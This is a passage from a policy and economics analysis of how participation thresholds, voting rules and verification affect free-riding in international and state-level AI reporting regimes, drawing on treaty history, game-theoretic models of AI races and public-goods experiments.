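A threshold of eight works only if the members would abandon the regime when one of them leaves. But if one left, the other seven would still gain 2.5 each by going ahead without it. They would therefore have good reason to lower the threshold to seven, and the party that left would get 7 instead of 3.5. A second party could then leave for the same reason, and then a third. That would reduce the group to five, at which point the members would abandon the regime if another left. If the parties can freely renegotiate the threshold, it achieves no more than they could have had without it.

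Kohnz anticipated this objection and replied that groups that hold together without a threshold are usually very small, so a country that wrecks an agreement can expect little cooperation afterwards. This reply is only partly right in the ten-party example. A party that refused to join a ten-party regime would get 5 if the others fell back to a group of five without it, less than the 5.5 it would have got by joining. If the other nine carried on, it would get 9. A member of an eight-party regime would do better by leaving in either case, as long as it could stay outside whatever group remained.

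Governments sometimes revise a treaty's terms to get it started. In 1994, for example, states used a new agreement to revise the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention before it took effect. Koplow (2017) cited this precedent when he proposed a supplementary agreement that would let a stalled treaty begin among a large "coalition of the willing", though he called the method cumbersome.

A threshold has some force because it is hard to renegotiate. In a US interstate compact, which is a binding agreement between states, each legislature passes the same text, including the condition for taking effect. If seven states wanted to go ahead with a compact that required eight, all seven legislatures would generally have to pass a new version. The compact that lets ambulance staff work across state lines took effect in 2017, when Georgia became the tenth state to enact it, and had 25 members by October 2025.

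Sometimes the threat is believable because a smaller group would achieve nothing. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact commits its members to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate with the most votes nationwide. It takes effect only when members hold 270 electoral votes, a majority of the total. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia have joined since 2006, with 222 votes between them, so the compact is still not in effect. Its members have no reason to start early, because with 222 votes they could not guarantee the result. AI reporting has no such natural minimum. Incident reports from seven jurisdictions are nearly as useful as reports from eight, so a group of seven would probably go ahead without the eighth.

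The threshold is an even weaker incentive once the regime has begun. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end because its membership falls below the number it needed to start, unless its text says so. The eighth member can therefore ratify, wait for the regime to take effect and then withdraw if the treaty allows it. A notice period delays the gain from leaving but does not remove it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommended four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone had built a frontier data centre. If an outsider began building one, members could then leave the treaty's limit in time to stay ahead. That recommendation is for a treaty capping training compute, a much heavier commitment than reporting.

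### Who sets the threshold

Parties that expect to free-ride may still vote for a minimum participation threshold. In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) modelled countries that first choose a threshold, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. In their model, the countries choose a threshold that affects the outcome, and only some of them sign. They concluded that this explains why all the negotiating countries often agree to a threshold even though some do not intend to sign.

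In the ten-party example, an outsider gets 5 if there is no threshold, 8 if the threshold is eight and 9 if it is nine. A government that is sure it will stay out therefore has good reason to support a threshold of nine and to oppose ten, which would require it to join. So support for an ambitious rule in negotiations is poor evidence that a government means to adopt the regime.

When countries differ, bargaining power affects the choice of participation threshold. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) found that requiring everyone to take part would be efficient, but that a country with enough influence over the threshold may use that influence to free-ride. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates to climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining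 power preferred high thresholds. This fits the theory, since a high threshold is one of the few ways a small country can make its participation depend on that of large ones. But delegates may also have answered according to what sounded fair.

Negotiators can also attract more members to a regime by demanding less of them. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004) found that somewhat weaker targets in a pollution agreement can attract enough extra members to reduce total pollution. As targets weaken, the benefit outsiders get from other countries' efforts falls faster than a member's own gain, so leaving becomes less tempting. For the same reason, a reporting regime with a short list of required test results might produce more evidence in total than one with a long list that few governments accept.

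### When some parties would lose

So far, every party gains if all ten adopt. Suppose instead that four of them face a cost of 12, perhaps because they would have to build a regulator from scratch, while the other six still face 4.5. Full adoption gives each party a benefit of 10, so the four would lose 2 each. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Who adopts | Gain to each of the six | Gain to each of the four | Total |
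|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | All ten | 5.5 | −2 | 25 |
| Two-thirds vote | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate consent, no threshold | Five of the six | 0.5 (5 for the one outside) | 5 | 27.5 |
| Separate consent, threshold of six | The six | 1.5 | 6 | 33 |
| Separate consent, threshold of eight or ten | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If six of ten parties favor the regime and four oppose it, the six can adopt it by majority vote and the four must comply. Under separate consent, each party is bound only if it agrees, so the four stay out whatever the others do. If the regime takes effect only once all ten have joined, any of the four can block it, and they do. A threshold of eight also fails, because it requires two of the four to join.

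Majority rule ends free-riding, but in this case it leaves the ten parties worse off in total than if only the six adopted. Adoption by each of the four costs that party 12 and is worth only 10 to all ten parties combined. Compared with the six adopting alone, binding the four gives the six a gain of 24 and the four a loss of 32, so the six could not fully compensate the four out of their gain. The vote also doesn't reflect how much each side gains or loses. If adoption cost each of the four 20, the regime would still pass by six votes to four, and the ten parties would be worse off in total than with no regime at all.

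Majority rule does better than unanimity when a party would lose from full adoption but its own adoption is worth more to the group than it costs. Suppose nine parties are as before, but the tenth values each adoption at only 0.5 and has a cost of 6. Full adoption would give it 5, less than its cost, so it would refuse to join and would block the regime under a unanimity rule. Yet its own adoption is worth 9.5 to the group, so a majority vote that binds it raises the total by 3.5. A payment of a little over 1 would leave it better off than if there were no regime.

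Without such a payment, the minority is made worse off for other people's benefit. People who lose a vote in a democracy commonly accept this because they took part in the decision, may win the next one and can go to court if the majority goes too far. Independent countries have no common electorate, and few would accept an unwelcome AI law just because six foreign governments had voted for it. A government that had to comply might do so in form only, for example by passing the law but not paying anyone to read the reports. Developers cannot vote in the legislature that regulates them, but they can lobby, which is much easier for the largest ones than for a start-up.

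A legislature can reduce the unfairness by exempting those for whom the duty costs most. California does something similar by requiring risk assessments at release only from developers with revenues above $500 million. If an exemption covers exactly the four high-cost parties, the majority gets the total of 33 without anyone's separate consent. But the legislature has to know which parties have high costs, and every developer has an incentive to claim that it does.

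Kohnz studied governments that choose a ratification threshold before any of them knows its own costs. If even a high-cost country's participation is worth more to the group than it costs, the best threshold requires everyone to ratify. If high-cost countries would never join, the best threshold is the lowest one that still persuades low-cost countries to ratify, since a higher one makes failure more likely. In this second case, the group does worse when countries ratify one after another than when they decide at the same time, because early decisions reveal information that leads some low-cost countries to hold back. Governments have been passing AI reporting laws one at a time, which is the worse order in her model.

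### Counting countries or counting computing power

A threshold can give some parties more weight than others. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was set to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and they accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals (UN Environment Programme, *Article 16*). Neither a few large consumers nor many small ones could bring the treaty into force on their own.

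The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 on greenhouse gases used the same design. To take effect, it needed ratification by 55 parties, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions (United Nations, 1997). The United States had produced 36% of those emissions and Russia 17% (Sun Journal). After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries had 64% between them, but only 47% without Russia, so Russian ratification became essential (UN News, *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*). By the time Russia ratified in late 2004, 124 countries had already done so, more than twice the number required. The treaty took effect in February 2005 without the United States.

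A threshold based on shares gives bargaining power to any party whose share the others cannot replace. A treaty's success is also hard to attribute to its threshold alone. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and offered payments to poorer countries that joined, and both helped persuade India to sign in 1992, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

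An AI reporting regime could look very different depending on what its enactment rule counts. The Council of Europe's convention on AI counts ratifications. A reporting treaty that did the same could take effect among eight countries with no frontier developers and produce no reports. Suppose instead that the treaty counted shares of frontier training compute, and that the United States had 70%, China 20% and everyone else 10% (the figures are invented). A two-thirds threshold would let the United States start the regime alone, and the others could not start it without the United States. An 85% threshold would require both the United States and China, so either could block the regime. Adding a minimum of eight countries would bring in other governments but leave both vetoes in place.

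Finke assumed that an agreement to limit AI would include the NATO countries and China, with American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States and China do most of the training, almost any threshold high enough to cover the frontier can't be met without them. A threshold based on chip production would make Taiwan essential, because the Taiwanese company TSMC is the leading maker of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, stresses that any AI agreement has to deal with Taiwan for this reason. A threshold based on sales of AI services would give more weight to the EU, which has a large market but few frontier developers.

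Negotiators would also have to choose which year's figures set each country's weight. Montreal and Kyoto used figures for 1986 and 1990, so no country could change its weight during the talks. Emissions change slowly enough for that to work, but training compute grows so quickly that a country's share could be out of date before the treaty took effect. Recalculating the shares every year would mean depending on the figures that Ansari found regulators cannot independently check.

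### Rules that bind unless someone objects

Most enactment rules leave the existing policy in place if nobody acts. Tsebelis calls the outcome of inaction the "default solution" and points out that it can be something other than the existing policy. Under tacit acceptance, the new rule is the default, and a government has to act to avoid it.

Tacit acceptance helps when governments are slow or distracted rather than opposed. A ministry that would never find time to get a new incident form through parliament may be content to let one take effect. It does much less to prevent free-riding. In the ten-party example, with its fixed cost of 4.5, each party would be 3.5 better off outside, so it would object unless the resulting embarrassment or damaged relations outweighed that gain. The rule therefore suits technical updates, such as a new method of counting compute, better than the original decision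 to require reports.

The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* had a stronger version of the same idea. Its 50% cut in consumption was to apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so a single country could not escape the cut by objecting. For later changes to the limits, the *Montreal Protocol* requires members to seek consensus and, as a last resort, to decide by a two-thirds vote. Each government had to consent separately to join, but by joining it accepted something close to majority rule on later changes. A reporting treaty could let its members update the compute threshold in the same way, without new ratifications every time the figure went out of date.

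The drawback is less democratic control, because a legislature that approves the original treaty may find its country bound by later duties it never debated. Some constitutions also limit how far a government can agree to such duties in advance.

### Deference clauses and pre-emption

A deference clause can lower the cost of adopting a regime when another authority already has one. If accepting that authority's reports cut the cost in the ten-party example from 4.5 to 0.8, a party would gain 0.2 by adopting the regime regardless of what the others did, so no threshold would be necessary. A government would save less if it still had to hire people to read the reports. The clause also needs to entitle the government to copies, since some reports go to the first authority in confidence.

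Deference also lets rules change without a new vote. If one state accepts compliance with another's law "as amended", the other state's legislature can change what developers must do in the first state. This keeps the regime common, much as tacit acceptance does, but it also spreads any repeal or weakening. A state can avoid this by accepting only the version in force on a given date, but the two regimes may then drift apart. Someone also has to decide which foreign or state rules are equivalent. Developers will tend to pick the least demanding rules if the choice is theirs, while an official given the decision becomes a veto player.

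When Congress pre-empts, or overrides, state law on a subject, the House, the Senate and the president make a single decision for all fifty states, including those that would never have legislated. A federal law can set a minimum and let states demand more, set a single standard that states may not exceed, or forbid state rules and require nothing in their place. If the ten parties were states and five had already adopted, a federal reporting duty for everyone would raise the total gain from 27.5 to 55, while a federal law that cancelled the five state laws without a replacement would reduce the gain to zero.

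The same veto players would make a federal law hard to correct later, so Congress would have reason to let an agency adjust the compute threshold, as the European Commission can.

The prospect of pre-emption can affect states before Congress acts. A legislature may decide not to spend months on a bill that a federal law could soon displace, or it may hurry to pass one in the hope that Congress will copy it. States that stop adopting while Congress is debating may be waiting to see whether their own laws would survive, even if they look like free-riders relying on California's reports.

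## Formal models of AI developers and states choosing whether to cooperate

In the ten-party example, a party that stays out saves the cost of adopting the regime but gains nothing at the others' expense. Competing developers and states may also gain an advantage over rivals that hold back. Researchers have modelled this competition since the 2010s. Most of their models are about restraint, such as slowing development or spending more on safety, which costs far more than reporting. They are still relevant to reporting because cooperation in many of them depends on what each side can find out about the other.

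### Early models: racing, trust and group size

In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers race to build a powerful AI system, and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cite its finding that the front-runner takes more risks when it has a close competitor. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, write that in the same model, developers who know too much about a rival's progress may skimp on safety. That would be an argument against some kinds of reporting, but the developers in this model choose only once, so they cannot respond to what a rival does later.

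Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, set out a simpler choice between two developers. Each one either cooperates, by investing enough in safety, or defects. Let p be the probability that a developer gives to the other one cooperating. It should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects while the other cooperates, and d if both defect. Five things therefore favour cooperation: trust that the other will cooperate (a high p), large gains from cooperating together (a high a), little harm from cooperating alone (a b that is not too low), little advantage from exploiting the other (a low c) and large losses if both defect (a low d).

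Suppose that a developer's payoff is 4 if both developers cooperate, 0 if it cooperates alone, 3 if it defects alone and 1 if both defect. It should cooperate if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If the payoff from defecting alone rises to 3.5, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure. If that payoff rises to 5, it does better by defecting even when it is certain that the other will cooperate. Reports can make each developer more confident that the other will cooperate by giving it evidence of how the other behaves. They cannot help in the last case unless they also change the payoffs, for example by exposing a careless developer to fines or lost customers.

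*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) studies how cooperation spreads when people copy whoever is doing better. It simulates 100 AI researchers in groups of up to 20. Each researcher decides whether to follow an ethical norm, which means giving up some of their resources. If too few people in a group follow it, everyone in that group risks losing part of what they have.

Cooperation spread more easily in small groups, because each member is more likely to decide the outcome. Take a group of five that needs three cooperators. If each of the other four has an even chance of cooperating, the fifth member's choice decides the outcome 37.5% of the time. In a group of 20 that needs ten, the figure is 17.6%. If failure costs each member half of their wealth on average, cooperating is worth about 19% of a member's wealth in the small group and 9% in the large one. So a norm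 that costs each member 10% of their wealth is worth following only in the small group.

LaCroix and Mohseni recommended voluntary agreements in small groups, each covering a single policy, rather than one package of policies for everyone. They argued that a party to a package must be willing and able to carry out everything in it. Their argument for small groups is harder to apply to AI risk because, in their model, a group that cooperates protects itself, while three careful developers cannot protect themselves from a disaster caused by a fourth. Small agreements make more sense for report formats, where the members save work even if nobody else joins.

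The Anh Han and colleagues used evolutionary models of AI races to study voluntary commitments and sanctions. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) objects that such approaches rely on a regulator without explaining who would pay for it or give it legal authority when the parties have no common government.

### When two rivals would hold back

Roussel and colleagues modelled two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts. Each state's choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much winning is worth, how uncertain the technology is and how bad a catastrophe would be.

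If both states consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both fear losing to the other more than they fear a catastrophe, they race. Between these extremes, each state may be willing to pause only if it is sure that the other will too, so the obstacle is trust. Or the leading state may pause while the trailing one races because it sees a chance to overtake. These results depend on the assumption that a catastrophe can be worse for a state than losing to its rival. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

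In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can continuously adjust how fast they develop AI. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which profit grows with a firm's own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with the rival's. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot stay at the safe pace, because each would rather race. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, they can stay at the safe pace, and a firm facing a rival that always races does better by slowing down for a while. Between these limits, racing together and holding back together are both stable,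 meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh then added a delay before each firm can see its rival's latest AI model. In the middle range, a firm holds back because its rival would respond to racing by racing too. A longer delay lets a firm that races secretly build a bigger lead before its rival responds. With the values above, a constant risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, holding back together is worth 0.400 relative to a firm's current profits, and racing together is worth 0.345. Racing secretly is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but 0.417 if it never notices. Firms stop holding back when the delay exceeds about 0.61 of the formal model's time units.

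Reporting therefore has a benefit that the ten-party example leaves out, because developers that disclosed what their unreleased models could do would shorten the delay and make restraint easier to sustain. The delay matters only in the middle range of risk. At lower risk, firms race even if they can see everything, and at higher risk they can hold back however long the delay is. The result also explains why information looked dangerous in the 2016 model, where a developer chooses once and can use news of a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. When developers keep choosing, they can respond to a rival's move, and the prospect of a response discourages the move. Poor monitoring does matter at high risk in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model in which firms choose when to stop. Each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, but when firms cannot monitor each other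 well, they enter a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give up first.

### When cheating does not pay

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines when two powers would keep an AI agreement that either could break in secret. The hardware is a processor, built in alongside an AI chip, that would let outsiders verify how the owner uses the chip. Quick detection matters because it leaves the violator less time to build a lead.

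They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Let U be the value of winning a race, D the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe. Cheating does not pay if

U × (1 − D) × W < 1

With U at 1.5 and D at 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as W is below 0.74, so a country would need odds of about three to one in its favour before cheating made sense. If D is above 1 − 1/U, which is one-third here, cheating does not make sense even for a country that is sure to win. Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/U, but that does not follow from their inequality.

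The decision to join works the same way, except that one country may already be ahead. A country with an 80% chance of winning would have an expected payoff of 1.08 from racing, so it would turn down an agreement worth 1. Its rival could persuade it to join by offering concessions worth a little more than 0.08.

Tighter controls do not always make an agreement more stable. Chips that blocked forbidden uses would prevent most cheating, but a country that found a way around the block would gain a large advantage over rivals still bound by it. If the chips only revealed how their owners used them, rivals could respond quickly to cheating.

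### How much monitoring an agreement needs

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring a pause in AI development would need and how much the two sides would be willing to pay for. In Gan's scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop making their models more capable, but either could resume in secret. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and the other does not respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other pauses.

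Let m be the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret advance, in findings per month, and η the cost of each unit of monitoring to each country. The cheat needs w months before its lead becomes decisive. It escapes detection for that long with probability e^(−mw) and gets T. If monitoring exposes it sooner, the other country restarts its own programme, and both get R. Complying is at least as good as this gamble if m is large enough. But a country will not spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, which is C − R. An agreement is therefore possible only if some value of m satisfies both conditions for both countries:

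ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (C − R) / η

With Gan's payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so the minimum is 0.383/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. With η at 27, the maximum is 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The minimum is below the maximum, so an agreement is possible, and the monitoring does not have to be very good. A cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, although about two in three attempts would still succeed.

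The gap between the minimum and the maximum narrows as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months, but don't improve their models. A secret project that starts later has more compute, so it catches up with the leader's paused models sooner. That shortens w and raises the minimum but doesn't change the maximum.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Minimum monitoring that deters cheating | Maximum both countries would pay for |
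|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 |

The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden on the countries would outweigh the benefit of the pause. The leader's visible lead has not changed by then, so it is a poor guide to how long the agreement will last.

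Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement possible until month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If both countries did the same amount of safety research and this were verified, the pause would be more valuable, which would extend the limit to month 25.5. Closely matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

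### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured these payoffs. Aarne and Petrie chose a value of 1.5 for winning as a compromise between states that want as much power as possible and states that mainly want to keep what they have. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops from 0.74 to 0.56. They concede that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold is 0.61.

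Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The dates when an agreement is possible also depend heavily on the risks he assumes. His main example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When he used the risks from the scenario behind the rest of his model, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, an agreement was possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to do so is not credible. When he lowered the chance that a race ends in catastrophe to 28%, the agreement lasted only until month 0.1 because there was too little to gain from it.

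The models are better evidence about which conditions matter. Faster detection and cheaper monitoring make an agreement easier to keep, and a bigger prize for winning makes it harder. More danger can make an agreement easier or harder to keep, because it makes cooperation more valuable but can also undermine the threat that supports it. Even when the inequality in Gan's model is satisfied and an agreement is possible, the countries may still race if each expects the other to.

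### A broker for deals among a few developers

Kapelko proposes a way to reward cooperation without a government. A broker would arrange deals in which developers share computing power, data or technical discoveries. It would charge a "Pigouvian" fee on each deal, equal to the harm the deal does to others by speeding up the race, and spend the money on safety research.

In an invented example, two developers could gain 20 between them by sharing. Finding what to share, drafting the contract and checking that both sides keep to it would cost them 25, so they do not make a deal alone. If a broker does this work for a fee of 8, each developer gains 6. Once they have met, they might try to leave the broker out of the next deal and save 4 each. If the broker would then exclude them from all later deals, and they expect one deal per period worth 6 to each of them, they would lose more than they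 save as long as they value a gain next period at more than 40% of the same gain now.

The organiser's fee comes out of gains that developers could not get without the organiser. The proposal works only if direct deals are too expensive, which Kapelko thinks is typical of the big developers, and if the safety research does not also make AI more capable. If safety and capability research overlap beyond a certain point, no number of deals would let safety catch up in time.

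A broker could also support a reporting regime by dealing only with developers that file reports, which would make access to deals a selective incentive. This incentive would be weakest for a leading developer with little to gain from sharing, even though others would most want to read that developer's reports.

### Joining without complying

Many models treat joining an agreement and keeping it as the same decision. LaCroix and Mohseni, for example, assume that people who say they will cooperate do so. When they apply their model to a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, they count ratification as cooperation. In practice, a developer can sign a pledge and then publish very little, and a government can pass a law and not enforce it.

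Suppose that a party in the ten-party example can file reports that look complete but give the others no information, which reduces its payoff by 0.5 instead of 4.5. If the other nine report honestly, this party ends up with 8.5, compared with 5.5 if it had also been honest. A participation threshold doesn't prevent this, because the party still counts as a member. Honest reporting leaves the party at least as well off only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least 3. With a penalty of 10, the others would need to catch a false report at least 30% of the time.

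Regulators are poorly placed to do this for compute. None of the three regimes Ansari examined had an independent technical way to check developers' figures or confirm that they had disclosed every relevant training run. Regulators also could not tell whether a developer had stayed below a threshold by splitting up training or by having a smaller model learn from a larger one. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

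*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared uses of compute are as described, and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. Of the six approaches it identifies, three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

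The same division applies to other things developers report. An outside evaluator with access to a model can repeat a test and compare the results. If a developer leaves out an incident, there may be nothing to compare, and the regulator will probably learn of it only if an employee speaks up or the harm becomes public. A growing list of adopters is therefore weak evidence against free-riding. Reports that disclose things developers would have preferred to keep quiet would be better evidence.

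### What changes when cooperation is cheap

A developer may lose the race if it pauses, but reporting only takes some staff time and perhaps reveals some secrets. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoners' dilemmas, standard-setting as a coordination problem, and the adoption of safe practices as a "stag hunt", in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. By this classification, reporting is more like setting standards or adopting safe practices than like racing.

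A small cost does not by itself remove the incentive to free-ride. In the ten-party example, only two parties adopt even when the cost falls to 1.5.

Duties that are easy to meet can also be hard to enforce. In Gan's inequality, applied to reporting, if the temptation to cheat falls to a tenth, from 0.7 to 0.07, while the gain from cooperation stays at 1.5, the minimum level of monitoring drops to about an eighth, well below what the parties would fund. If the gain from cooperation also falls to a tenth, the minimum returns to its original 0.0319, because it depends on the ratio between the payoffs, but the parties would fund only 0.0056. They could not agree unless the cost of monitoring fell by a factor of nearly six. A reporting regime that does little good may therefore go unmonitored, even if developers have little to gain by breaking it.

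Growing compute is less of a problem for reporting than for a pause. Filing a false report does not move a developer closer to the frontier, and its rivals have not stopped work. Rivals therefore lose less by trusting the developer than they would under a pause, so governments and developers can start a reporting regime before they can reliably check the reports. Starting a pause without reliable checks would be much riskier.

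But some reports are riskier for a developer than others. A routine account of a model's intended uses carries little risk. If a company's tests show that its new model could help someone build a weapon, an honest report might delay the release, invite lawsuits and alert competitors to what the model can do. The temptation to leave something out is then similar to the temptation to race, and it is strongest for the information that other developers and governments most need.

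## Laboratory experiments on free-riding, thresholds and leadership

The formal models assume that each party cares only about its own payoff and correctly predicts what the others will do. Economists have tested these assumptions by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play simplified versions of the choice between joining and staying out.

### The standard game

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports a version of the public-goods game, run in Amsterdam, in which four players each receive 20 points a round. They simultaneously decide how many points to put into a common pot, and they keep the rest. Every point in the pot pays 0.4 points to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. If nobody contributes, each player ends the round with 20. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. But a player who keeps all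 20 while the other three give everything ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44. Each contributed point returns only 0.4 points to the giver, so a player who wants only money gives nothing, whatever the others do.

The players in Amsterdam contributed 12.4 points on average in the first round, but only 0.7 by the twentieth. In most experiments of this kind, contributions likewise start at a middling level and then decline. People begin by contributing far more than the strict version of Olson's argument predicts and end close to its prediction.

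The decline depends on how costly it is to contribute. When Kosfeld and colleagues raised the return per unit contributed from 0.4 to 0.65, the average contribution over all twenty rounds rose from 5.0 to 12.4, and players still gave 7.1 in the last round. In the ten-party example, an adopter gets back 1 for a cost of 4.5, or 0.22 per unit, which is less than in either game. If adoption cost only 1.5, an adopter would get back 0.67 per unit, about as much as in the more generous game. The theory predicts that only two of the ten parties would adopt at that cost, but the experimental results suggest that more would, at least for a while.

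### Agreements that leave someone out

Kosfeld and colleagues then let other groups form a body that bound its members to contribute all their points. In each round, players said whether they were willing to join. Those who were willing learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to form the body, and a single vote against blocked it. Members shared a running cost of 2 points. Players outside the body could still contribute nothing.

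With a return of 0.4, members gain from the body once there are three of them. Each then gets 23.3 points, compared with 20 if there is no body and nobody contributes. The fourth player gets 44 points by staying out and would get only 31.5 by joining, so Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements predicts a body of three. With a return of 0.65, it predicts a body of two.

The table shows how often the willing players went ahead. Eleven groups played each version for 20 rounds.

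| Players willing to join | Bodies formed, return of 0.4 | Bodies formed, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 18 |
| 2 | 1 of 34 | 15 of 40 |
| 3 | 15 of 65 | 22 of 59 |
| 4 | 79 of 114 | 90 of 99 |
| All attempts | 95 of 220 (43%) | 132 of 216 (61%) |

Most of the bodies that formed included all four players. Groups achieved full participation in 36% of all rounds with the lower return and 41% with the higher one. When only three players were willing to join, those three rejected the agreement in 77% of cases with the lower return and 63% with the higher, although each would have gained from it.

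These rates overstate how many players objected, because one vote could block the body. If three players vote independently and each has a 39% chance of refusing, they will reject 77% of proposals.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Some could also have been a bargaining tactic, since the same four people played together throughout and refusing in one round might have pushed the holdout to join in the next. Either way, the result counts against Barrett's prediction. An agreement that would benefit all its members may still fail because a conspicuous free-rider stays outside it.

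The option of forming a body more than doubled average contributions when the return was lower, from 5.0 to 10.6 points. When the return was higher, the increase from 12.4 to 14.1 was not statistically significant. Failed attempts to form a body may also have reduced contributions. In the higher-return game, players whose group had just failed gave 8.5 points on average, against 12.4 in groups that never had the option. That difference was only marginally significant, and uncooperative groups would be more likely to fail anyway.

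### Who sets the terms

*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) compared five rules, each with 100 students in groups of ten. A player could contribute any amount from 0 to 100. Each unit paid 10 points to everyone in the group, and the cost to the contributor was the square of the amount, so every further unit cost more than the last. A selfish player would contribute 5, and if everyone did so, each would earn 475 points. The group would do best if everyone contributed 50, which would earn each player 2,500 points.

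Under three of the rules, players first chose whether to join a coalition. There was no second vote, so those who joined could not back out after seeing who had stayed outside.

| Rule | Average coalition size | Average contribution per player |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition, everyone chooses freely | none | 12.3 |
| Members must contribute what is best for the coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Members must contribute half of that | 3.2 | 8.5 |
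| Members each propose a minimum and the lowest one binds them | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| All ten must take part and the lowest proposal binds them | 10 | 22.1 |

With the full requirement, coalitions had close to the three members that theory predicts. When the requirement was halved, no extra members joined and contributions fell. Coalitions should have grown to six, by the same logic as Finus's argument that modest targets bring in more members. Membership did grow when members could set the terms themselves after seeing how many others had joined.

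Larger coalitions, however, agreed on a smaller share of what would have been best for them. A single low proposal binds every member, and a larger coalition is more likely to include someone who proposes little. Even when all ten players had to take part, some groups gradually reached the ideal contribution, while in others a few players kept the contribution low by repeatedly proposing little. With only ten groups under each rule, the gains over free choice in the last two rows are weakly significant.

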